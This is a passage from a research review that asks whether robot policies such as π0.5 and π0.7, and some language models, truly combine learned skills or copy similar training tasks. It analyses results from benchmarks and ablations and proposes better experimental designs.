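However, a skill can get worse for reasons other than failed recombination. Some ATOM-Bench combinations require more of a skill than the single-skill task did. In training, the Franka arm has to stand one bottle upright, but a combination requires it to do this with two. If the attempts are independent, a robot that manages one bottle 40% of the time would manage two only 16% of the time. The beans are in a cup in the training task for pouring, but in a dish in both pouring combinations. A cleaner design would test each skill with the same objects and number of repetitions as the combination.

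Wu and colleagues also reworded the instructions for six tasks on the two-armed robot. On the four single-skill tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. On the two tasks that combined skills, its success rate fell from 60% to 40% and from 50% to 20%. They conclude that combined skills are much more sensitive to wording, but each task had ten attempts, so the drops amount to two and three attempts.

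### MESA and the language following rate

MESA, a simulated benchmark by Wilcox and colleagues, separates misread instructions from other failures. Its single-arm version has 70 training tasks, with 100 demonstrations each, and 20 held-out tasks composed of familiar subtasks. Every scene contains several object-destination pairs from training, so the image alone does not identify the task. To check this, the researchers gave π0.5 random instructions from the benchmark. The policy's success rate dropped sharply, and it succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

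The simulator also records when the robot completes a different task that was possible in the scene. If S is the rate at which it completes the instructed task and D the rate at which it completes a different one, the language following rate is

L = S / (S + D)

π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of attempts on trained tasks and 46.7% on new combinations. Its language following rates were 87.6% and 81.5%. Solving the formula for D gives an approximate breakdown of its attempts:

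| Outcome | Trained tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the instructed task | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Completes a different task | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Completes no task | 28.3% | 42.7% |

Less than two points of the 16-point drop in success come from attempts that completed the wrong task, and the rest comes from attempts that completed no task. Wilcox and colleagues point out that the latter are ambiguous, because the robot may have misread the instruction, executed it badly or both.

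The comparison between 62.8% and 46.7% is fair only if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, and they are not. Averaging the published results for individual tasks by the structure of the task gives a much clearer picture. The table includes PG-FM, a policy that starts from a vision-language model but has no robot data other than MESA's training set:

| Structure of the task | π0.5, trained | π0.5, new | PG-FM, trained | PG-FM, new |
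|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object somewhere | 71.0% | 69.5% | 39.5% | 37.3% |
| Open a container and put an object in | 54.1% | 57.0% | 17.4% | 13.5% |
| Put an object in a container and close it | 47.0% | – | 19.2% | – |
| Open a container, put an object in and close it | – | 33.0% | – | 0.5% |
| Put two objects in the same place | – | 4.5% | – | 0.0% |

When the structure was familiar, both policies did about as well on new combinations of object and destination as on trained ones. There were only 12 such held-out tasks, and success varied widely among them, so differences of a few points mean little.

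This is good evidence that the policies recombined objects and destinations. If the task is "put the mushroom on the tray", copying the trained task "put the mushroom in the bowl" fails. The policy also cannot infer the task from the scene alone, because the scene allows several tasks. π0.5 may have practised some of these pairs during its pretraining on robot data, but PG-FM had no such pretraining. A policy that adds separate contributions from the object and the destination could still produce this result.

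The drop in π0.5's average comes entirely from the eight tasks with a new structure. Four of them require the robot to open a container, put something in and close it. Training covered the first two steps together and the last two together, but never all three. The first and third rows suggest that, after placing an object, π0.5 closes the container about 47/71, or 66%, of the time. If closing succeeds independently of the earlier steps, the full task should succeed 0.54 × 0.66, or about 36%, of the time, which is close to the measured 33%. The estimate is rough, because putting an object in a drawer is probably harder than putting it on a tray, but weak individual skills could explain most of these failures.

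Failures at placing a single object cannot explain the failures with two. If each placement succeeds 71% of the time, both would succeed about half the time if they were independent, and at least 42% of the time even if they were not. π0.5 succeeded in only 4.5% of trials. Every training task ended after one object, so the policy had no practice in going back for a second. It may also have misinterpreted instructions that name two objects. Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 more tasks to the training data, but π0.5's success on the new combinations did not improve. These tasks used the same verbs with different objects, so they probably didn't teach the policy to continue with a second object.

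Another way to compare the difficulty of two sets of tasks is to test a system that trained on neither. In MESA's two-armed version, the general-purpose model GPT-6.1-Sol controlled the robot without training on the benchmark. It succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at the tasks the other policies had trained on and 34.7% of attempts at the combinations, which suggests that the combinations are somewhat harder in themselves. π0.5's success rate fell much further, from 68.7% to 37.5%. However, the two systems may be weak at different tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol did particularly badly at passing objects from one arm to the other and at operating containers with moving parts.

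### What the robot does when it fails

The tasks that a robot completes by mistake can show whether it copies. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, took the six pick-and-place tasks in LIBERO-Goal and built five new ones from the same objects and destinations, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove. Four published policies averaged 89% to 97% on the six trained tasks but only 2% to 51% on the new ones. The researchers recorded the first task that the robot completed in each attempt at a new combination:

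| Policy | Instructed task | Trained task with the same object | Trained task with the same destination | Another trained task | No task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 31.3% |

In more than 80% of its failures, π0.5 completed a neighbour task. In one attempt, it picked up the wine bottle as instructed but put it on the rack, as it had learned to do in training. The robot could clearly grip and place the bottle. Completing a neighbour task is much more direct evidence of copying than a low success rate. The attempts that completed no task are less informative, and in some of them the robot never grasped the object.

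On MESA, the same model handled new pairs of object and destination about as well as trained ones. A likely reason for the difference is that LIBERO-Goal's training data has only six such pairs, all in one layout, whereas MESA's has dozens, in scenes that vary.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test on a real robot with four cubes and four plates in matching colours. The demonstrations only included cubes placed on plates of the same colour. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at these pairs and 9 of 60 attempts at pairs of different colours.

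The researchers then changed the training method but kept the same 80 demonstrations. Their method, CRAFT, pairs an image from one demonstration with an instruction for a combination that was never demonstrated. The skill needed at that moment, such as placing something on the green plate, does occur in another demonstration. CRAFT trains the network's internal representation of the new instruction so that it would produce the correct movement in that other demonstration. Success on the new combinations rose to 43 of 60, with no loss on the trained ones. A lack of demonstrations of the individual skills therefore cannot explain most of the original failures.

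A simpler remedy worked much less well. In simulation, the researchers trained policies on picking and placing as separate skills, then asked for one skill at a time. The policies no longer had to interpret a combined instruction, but success on new colour pairs was still only 13% to 26% across three models. In training, a robot placing something on the blue plate was always holding a blue cube, so the policies may have learned to depend on the cube's colour.

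### Counting only combinations whose parts succeed

Experimenters can also exclude combinations for which a system lacks a necessary skill. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) measure conditional composition success, the share of combinations that a system solves out of those for which it solves every part separately.

The test used four language models that read text and choose from a list of objects or actions recorded with a real robot. One instruction might ask for exactly two objects and exclude a third. The matching single-part instructions give only the number or only the exclusion, for the same objects in the same scene. This pairing avoids the mismatch between skills and combinations in ATOM-Bench.

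| Model | Single parts correct | Combinations correct | Conditional composition success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 64.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.8% | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% |

Mistral shows the clearest sign of failed recombination, because it solved nearly all the parts but failed on 39% of the combinations that qualified. Qwen solved only 5% of the combinations that both excluded an object and prohibited an action on another, but its conditional score is 100%, so those failures are counted as failures on the parts. Liu and colleagues do not report how many combinations qualified for each model, so Qwen's 100% could be based on very few.

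GLM-5's conditional score is surprisingly low for a model that solved almost every part and 94.9% of combinations. The 94.9% may be a share of individual instructions, and the conditional score a share of the families of four into which the benchmark groups them. If a model answers each instruction correctly 94.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers all four in a family correctly about 81% of the time.

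Applying the measure to robots would take more care, because their results vary between attempts. The researchers turned off random sampling in the language models, so one answer was enough to decide whether a model could solve a part. If a robot succeeds half the time at each of two skills, it will pass a single test of both in a quarter of cases. Even if it recombines the skills perfectly, it would then complete only about a quarter of the combinations that qualify. Experimenters would need to test each part many times and still compare the result with the independence baseline.

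### Language models that learn to nest functions

Some of the best evidence for composition comes from language models. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using artificial functions that transform strings of letters. They count a function f as a skill if the model can work out f(x) from x. After the model had learned the functions separately, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions, such as g(f(x)).

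The model learned to solve pairs that were absent from this training. Its accuracy on deeper problems also rose, from near zero to about 30% with three functions and about 15% with four, although it had never practised more than two at once. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same two-function problems did not have this effect. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task for which the model had learned only the separate skills.

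This design rules out most of the rival explanations, so success requires something close to functional composition. If one function reverses a string and another adds an "x" at the end, "ab" becomes "bax" when the reversal comes first and "xba" when it comes second. A sum with one fixed contribution per function would give the same answer for both orders. Copying the answer to a neighbouring problem usually gives the wrong string, and a memorised table has no entry for an untrained combination. Because the functions are artificial, the model is unlikely to have memorised their combinations before the experiment.

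The model still failed most of the deeper problems. If it had the same independent chance of applying each function correctly, 30% accuracy on three functions would imply about 67% per function and 20% on four. The measured 15% is only slightly lower, so accumulated errors could explain most of the decline from three functions to four.

Deeper problems are also longer, and Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse composition with the ability to handle greater length. With nested functions, a model could learn to apply the innermost function, write down the result and repeat. That would be real composition, but it might not extend to problems with another structure. Park and colleagues therefore used Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They sorted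 the solutions by the order in which the calculations depend on one another. The models generalised to more numbers and to arrangements absent from training. Some arrangements remained much harder than others at the same depth, so length alone does not determine difficulty.

Later studies disagree about where the ability to combine skills comes from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from problems with two parts to problems with three to five when the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The researchers describe this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model first practised combinations during reinforcement learning.

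The studies are closer on whether practising the parts alone is enough, since Yuan and colleagues also trained on combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills usually brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a solution required combining two of them.

*Composition-RL* (2026) reports results from training on chains of two mathematics problems, where solving the second requires the answer to the first. Accuracy on chains of three rose from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. The models also improved on standard tests, so some of the gain may come from solving the individual problems better. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* likewise found that training on combined tasks improves the separate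 skills. Researchers who train on combinations should therefore test the parts again afterwards, because they may otherwise mistake improvement on the parts for better recombination.

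## Claims of new skills in large pretrained robot models

To decide whether a combination is new, an experimenter must know what the policy trained on. For the largest robot models, even the developers don't know this in enough detail. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, which it had trained on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, recordings of earlier models performing tasks, open robot datasets, videos that people filmed while doing tasks, and material from the web. The model's developers, Ai and colleagues, acknowledge that they cannot determine which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen". A skill that a test requires may appear in the data under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. The developers did exclude recordings of models attempting the generalisation tests, which were one obvious source of overlap.

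Ai and colleagues use "compositional generalisation" to mean performing new tasks by combining skills from training in new ways. The company's announcement compares this to a language model that can translate into French and write JSON, a data format, and can therefore produce a translation in JSON. In practice, Ai and colleagues treat a task as new if they did not deliberately collect robot data for it. This is a weaker condition than the one for a held-out combination, which requires checking that the combination is missing from training. They report success rates that often exceed 90% on seen tasks and range from 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

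### The air fryer and its nearest recordings

In the best-known test, the robot has to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It earns one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the fryer.

The company's researchers wanted to know where the model had learned what an air fryer is. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two episodes they had recorded in a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, one of them labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". They also found related recordings of a Franka arm in DROID, an open dataset. The paper mentions similar appliances only in human data and outside datasets, so the two home recordings usefully add to its account.

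A robot that replayed either home recording would not load a sweet potato, so copying one of them cannot explain success on the whole task. Copying could still earn one of the four points, for closing the air fryer. Picking up a sweet potato is an ordinary grasp. Opening the air fryer and putting the food inside therefore test recombination most directly.

Even those steps may have close precedents that a search for air fryers would miss. Pulling out a basket by its handle is much like opening a drawer, but the label on a drawer recording is unlikely to mention an air fryer. Labels are a poor guide to behavioural similarity, which is what matters for copying. Researchers could also search for similar images and arm movements, then run the closest recorded behaviours in the test scene to see how many points they earn. Finding a near-duplicate would show that the task was not new, but a search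 that finds none may have missed one.

### Who supplied the steps

When Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 a single instruction to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

The coach did a large share of the composing by dividing the task into steps, putting them in order and deciding when each was complete. A live coach can also wait, or rephrase an instruction if the robot struggles. The policy only had to carry out one short instruction at a time, although "open" and "air fryer" may have been a new pairing, and each step started from wherever the previous one left the arm. A coached success is therefore not evidence that the policy can plan the sequence, and the uncoached attempt suggests that it could not do so reliably.

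Ai and colleagues coached earlier models through the same tasks, and those models did very poorly. π0.7's better result therefore depends on more than coaching, most likely on its greater ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. The comparison does not show whether π0.7 carries out each step by recombining skills or by copying a similar step from its larger dataset.

The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy. This second network takes the scene and the instructions so far as input and produces the next instruction. With it in place of the human coach, π0.7 performed five tasks about as well as it had with live coaching. No one had to demonstrate the movements, which is a considerable practical advantage. The result also shows that success did not depend on a person's judgement during the attempt.

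By then, however, the training data contained the order of the steps, so the high-level policy could have memorised one sequence of instructions for each task. To test whether it can plan, researchers could train it on coaching for some appliances and then give it a task on an appliance for which it had received no coaching. To isolate what the low-level policy contributes, they could fix the instructions before the attempt and score each step separately, starting from the position where the previous step ended.

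### New tasks without a coach

π0.7 also performed some short tasks without step-by-step help, including pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping headphones and scooping rice into a rice cooker. Success here cannot be credited to a person's plan, but copying is a serious possibility. The same paper reports that π0.7 can scoop coffee beans into a grinder, among tests of tasks that it had trained on. Scooping rice may need only a small change to that movement. One could measure this by giving the robot the rice and the rice cooker but the instruction for the beans. If it scooped the rice anyway, success with the correct instruction would be weak evidence of recombination.

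Some of the tests use deliberately unusual instructions, such as asking for the object one would use to eat soup. Ai and colleagues added these because they could not easily measure how new their other instructions were. π0.7 did better than its predecessors, but the soup instruction still requires the same movement as picking up a spoon. Only the description is new, and the model could interpret it using knowledge from its vision-language pretraining.

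The best test for distinguishing recombination from copying reverses a pattern in the data. In training, the robot puts rubbish in a rubbish bin and dishes in a dish bin, but in the test it must do the opposite with 12 objects, earning a point for each. A policy that ignored the instruction, or copied what it had done with the same object, would score zero. π0.7 did much better than earlier models. This is good evidence that it can separate an object from its usual destination, although a policy that adds one contribution from the object and another from the destination could also do so.

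Another reversed task, moving a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, is harder to interpret because opening and closing the two doors earns four of the six points. A robot that tried to move food in the usual direction could earn most of the points without moving the plate.

On this task, success also depended heavily on subgoal images, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces them from the current camera images and the instruction. If it generates a picture of the plate in the fridge, it has already combined the plate with the new destination, and π0.7 only has to find movements that produce that scene. The whole system may be recombining what it learned, but the result is weaker evidence that the policy moving the arm is doing so.

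### Folding shirts with another robot

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on folding a shirt with two UR5e industrial arms. Most of the folding data came from a smaller, lighter two-armed robot, and none from the UR5e. The model had trained on other UR5e tasks, so the test resembles a held-out combination in CompoSuite.

For comparison, ten experienced operators each made three attempts without a warm-up. They had practised controlling robots remotely for an average of 375 hours, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e.

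| | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80.0% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

With only about 30 human attempts, chance could move the operators' success rate by around 14 percentage points in either direction. The comparison still indicates how hard the task is for someone who has to transfer the same skill, but it does not measure how much of the task π0.7's training had already covered.

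The way the robot gripped the shirt is better evidence of whether the model copied recorded movements. On the smaller robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. Neither replaying the recorded movements nor using one behaviour for all robots can explain this change. The most plausible explanation is that the model combined a sequence of folds from one robot with a way of gripping from another.

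That would be recombination, but it could be additive. The image generator may also have contributed. The model could fold shirts without subgoal images, but it performed significantly better with them. Ai and colleagues suggest that the generator can draw what a suitable grip would look like on the new robot.

### Removing data

In the paper's most relevant ablation, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The version without the most varied data did much worse on several of the short unseen tasks. Because both versions had the same amount of data, quantity alone cannot explain the difference.

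As in the CompoSuite experiments with fewer training tasks, this result could come from either composing or copying. To distinguish the two, researchers could retrain the model without the recordings most similar to one test task, then compare it with a model retrained after removing the same number of recordings at random. For the air fryer, they would remove the two home episodes, the related DROID recordings and any human videos of the appliance. If performance hardly changed, those recordings would not explain the success. Retraining a five-billion-parameter model is expensive, but the company has already done it several times for its ablations.

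### A newer claim from Generalist AI

In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced a model that can attempt a task after receiving a single demonstration in its input, without any change to its weights. It averaged 59% success across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten small weight updates, using about 50 demonstrations per task, it averaged 83%.

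The demonstration shows the model the whole task, so neither figure measures zero-shot success. A claim about composition rests on a test with two separate demonstrations in the input, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking out money. The model performed both in sequence and produced linking movements that appeared in neither demonstration. Here too, a person chose the skills and their order. Since people often unzip a pouch to take something out, the full sequence may occur in the pretraining data.

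Generalist AI reports two controls for prior exposure to the tasks. In one, the real robot could follow demonstrations recorded in simulation, although its pretraining included no simulated data. The exact prompts were therefore new, but the pretraining data may have included real recordings of the same tasks.

The other control is a search of the pretraining data. The model was trained on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then given a dustpan instead. It used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. It could not have copied this movement from the brush demonstrations, and no person supplied the new plan. The company then searched the descriptions of 1,891,392 pretraining scenes for the closest activities and reports that these bear little resemblance to the task. This search was broader than the one for air fryers, but it compared only descriptions,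 so it could have missed similar movements with other tools, such as scooping with a spade.

Ten updates changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which is some evidence that pretraining supplied much of the skill. Generalist AI describes the process as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Pretraining may have taught the model the parts of the task but not how to combine them, or it may have included almost the same task.

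### How language researchers controlled for pretraining

Language researchers have tried to control for what a model might have seen in pretraining. The best-known precedent is *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022), which used COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates sentences into logical formulas. The training set might include "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", while the test uses it as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". A model pretrained on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen "hedgehog" as an object many times, so the word is no longer new in that role.

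Kim and colleagues compare this to a classic experiment in which children hear the made-up word "wug" and form the plural "wugs". A child could produce the plural of a real word, such as "slug", from memory.

They replaced the controlled words in two ways and trained the pretrained model T5 on the altered benchmark. One version used letter strings such as "bahufowu", which they checked were absent from T5's pretraining text. The other used new tokens, the units of text a model processes, so T5 had no prior knowledge of them. Overall accuracy on the generalisation test fell from 83% to 64–69% with letter strings and to 6–32% with new tokens.

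These falls could come from unfamiliar words or from failure to recombine them. To separate the two, the researchers also tested new sentences in which each word kept its role from training:

| Controlled word | Accuracy in the same role | Accuracy in a new role |
|---|---|---|
| Real English word | 97% | 96% |
| Letter string | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New token, random starting values | 79% | 37% |
| New token, other starting values | 38–40% | 7% |

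With letter strings, the model did no worse in the new role than in the old one, so the drop in performance seems to come from unfamiliar words, with little sign that the model failed to recombine them. With new tokens, performance dropped much further in the new role, which suggests that the model did fail to recombine them.

The lowest scores may understate the model's compositional ability, though. Kim and colleagues found that a smaller version of T5 reached 75% accuracy with new tokens without pretraining, but only 28% after full pretraining. Pretraining evidently made it harder for the model to use tokens added later. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirmed that replacing words sharply reduces the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining.

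Researchers can also estimate exposure without changing the test. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues did this for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They checked which pairings in the tests also occurred in COCO, a public image collection they used as a stand-in for the training data. Robotics researchers could do something similar with open datasets when a company does not release its own, but this would only give a lower limit on exposure.

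### A made-up object for robots

A robot equivalent of "wug" would be an object that someone designs after the model's training data are complete. Researchers could print an unusual shape, give it a made-up name and demonstrate it in only one task, such as "put the wug in dish 2". They would then run two tests:

- **Same task:** the robot puts the wug in dish 2 from new starting positions.
- **New combination:** the robot puts the wug in dish 3, which it has used only with other objects.

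If success were low on both, the object itself would be the problem. If the robot succeeded only with dish 2, it would have failed to recombine the object and destination. The dishes would have to be far enough apart that the same movement could not work for both.

A made-up object gives less experimental control than a made-up word, because an object's shape determines how a robot can grip it, whereas a word's form has little to do with its grammatical role. If an object called a "wug" resembles a cup, the policy can reuse its grip for a cup, so the movement would not be new even though the name and the pairing would be.

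Testing for a new movement would require an unusual mechanism, such as a lid that opens only if the robot presses it down while sliding it sideways. Researchers could demonstrate pressing and sliding separately on similar lids, then test the combination. They would also have to confirm that the robot can perform each movement separately on the test lid, since a failure might only mean that the lid is hard to move.

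### Whether the mechanism matters

Ai and colleagues suspect that the model mainly "remixes" familiar skills, which they argue is the essence of compositional generalisation. They write that "the ramifications are similar" whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts, because either way a user could prompt the robot instead of collecting data for every task.

Their comparison is between new behaviour and recombination, and recombination is indeed enough for the claim they make. But their own account of the data leaves open a further possibility, that the model already practised nearly the whole task under another label. To cover that case, the reply has to be broader:

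1. A user wants the robot to complete a task.
2. The robot completes it when prompted, without new data.
3. Copying and composing produce the same result on that task.
4. Therefore the user has no reason to care which of them the robot did.

The first premise is reasonable for most users, but the second is only partly true of current models. π0.7 needed coaching for the longer tasks and was less successful on unseen tasks than on familiar ones. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence's October announcement of a service for developers, still describes uploading data and fine-tuning a model for each application.

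The third premise is true of a task that the user has already tested in the conditions where the robot will work. The conclusion goes further, because a user who prompts a robot for any task that comes up also needs to know how it will do on untested tasks.

Suppose a robot is tested on 20 tasks in one kitchen, 15 that closely resemble its training tasks and five that do not, and it succeeds in 70% of attempts. A robot that copies might get this average by succeeding 90% of the time on the similar tasks and 10% of the time on the others. In another kitchen, where only five of the 20 tasks resemble training, its average would fall to 30%. A robot that composes, and succeeds 70% of the time on both kinds of task, would average 70% in both kitchens. The user therefore cannot tell from the first kitchen's average which robot they have.

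The mechanism also affects how a robot fails. In the tests on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 often responded to a new combination by competently completing a similar training task. A robot asked to put a metal dish in the oven may put it in the microwave instead, as it was trained to do with other dishes. Developers also need to know the mechanism because it determines which data would help. A policy that composes may need only a few more examples that link familiar parts, whereas one that copies needs examples close to each intended task.

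The practical reply holds for a fixed job. If a laundry wants a robot to fold one type of shirt and has tested it several hundred times on its own tables, the measured success rate is what matters. The reply also holds fairly well if mistakes do little harm and a person is available to coach the robot.

With very broad training data, the reply could apply to many more tasks, because a copying policy would nearly always have something suitable to copy. Such broad coverage is less realistic when the tasks vary in many independent ways.

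A user could also do without a theory of the mechanism if developers reported how success varies with a task's overlap with the training data. For models such as π0.7, this requires a usable measure of similarity between a test task and millions of recorded moments, including those labelled as something else.
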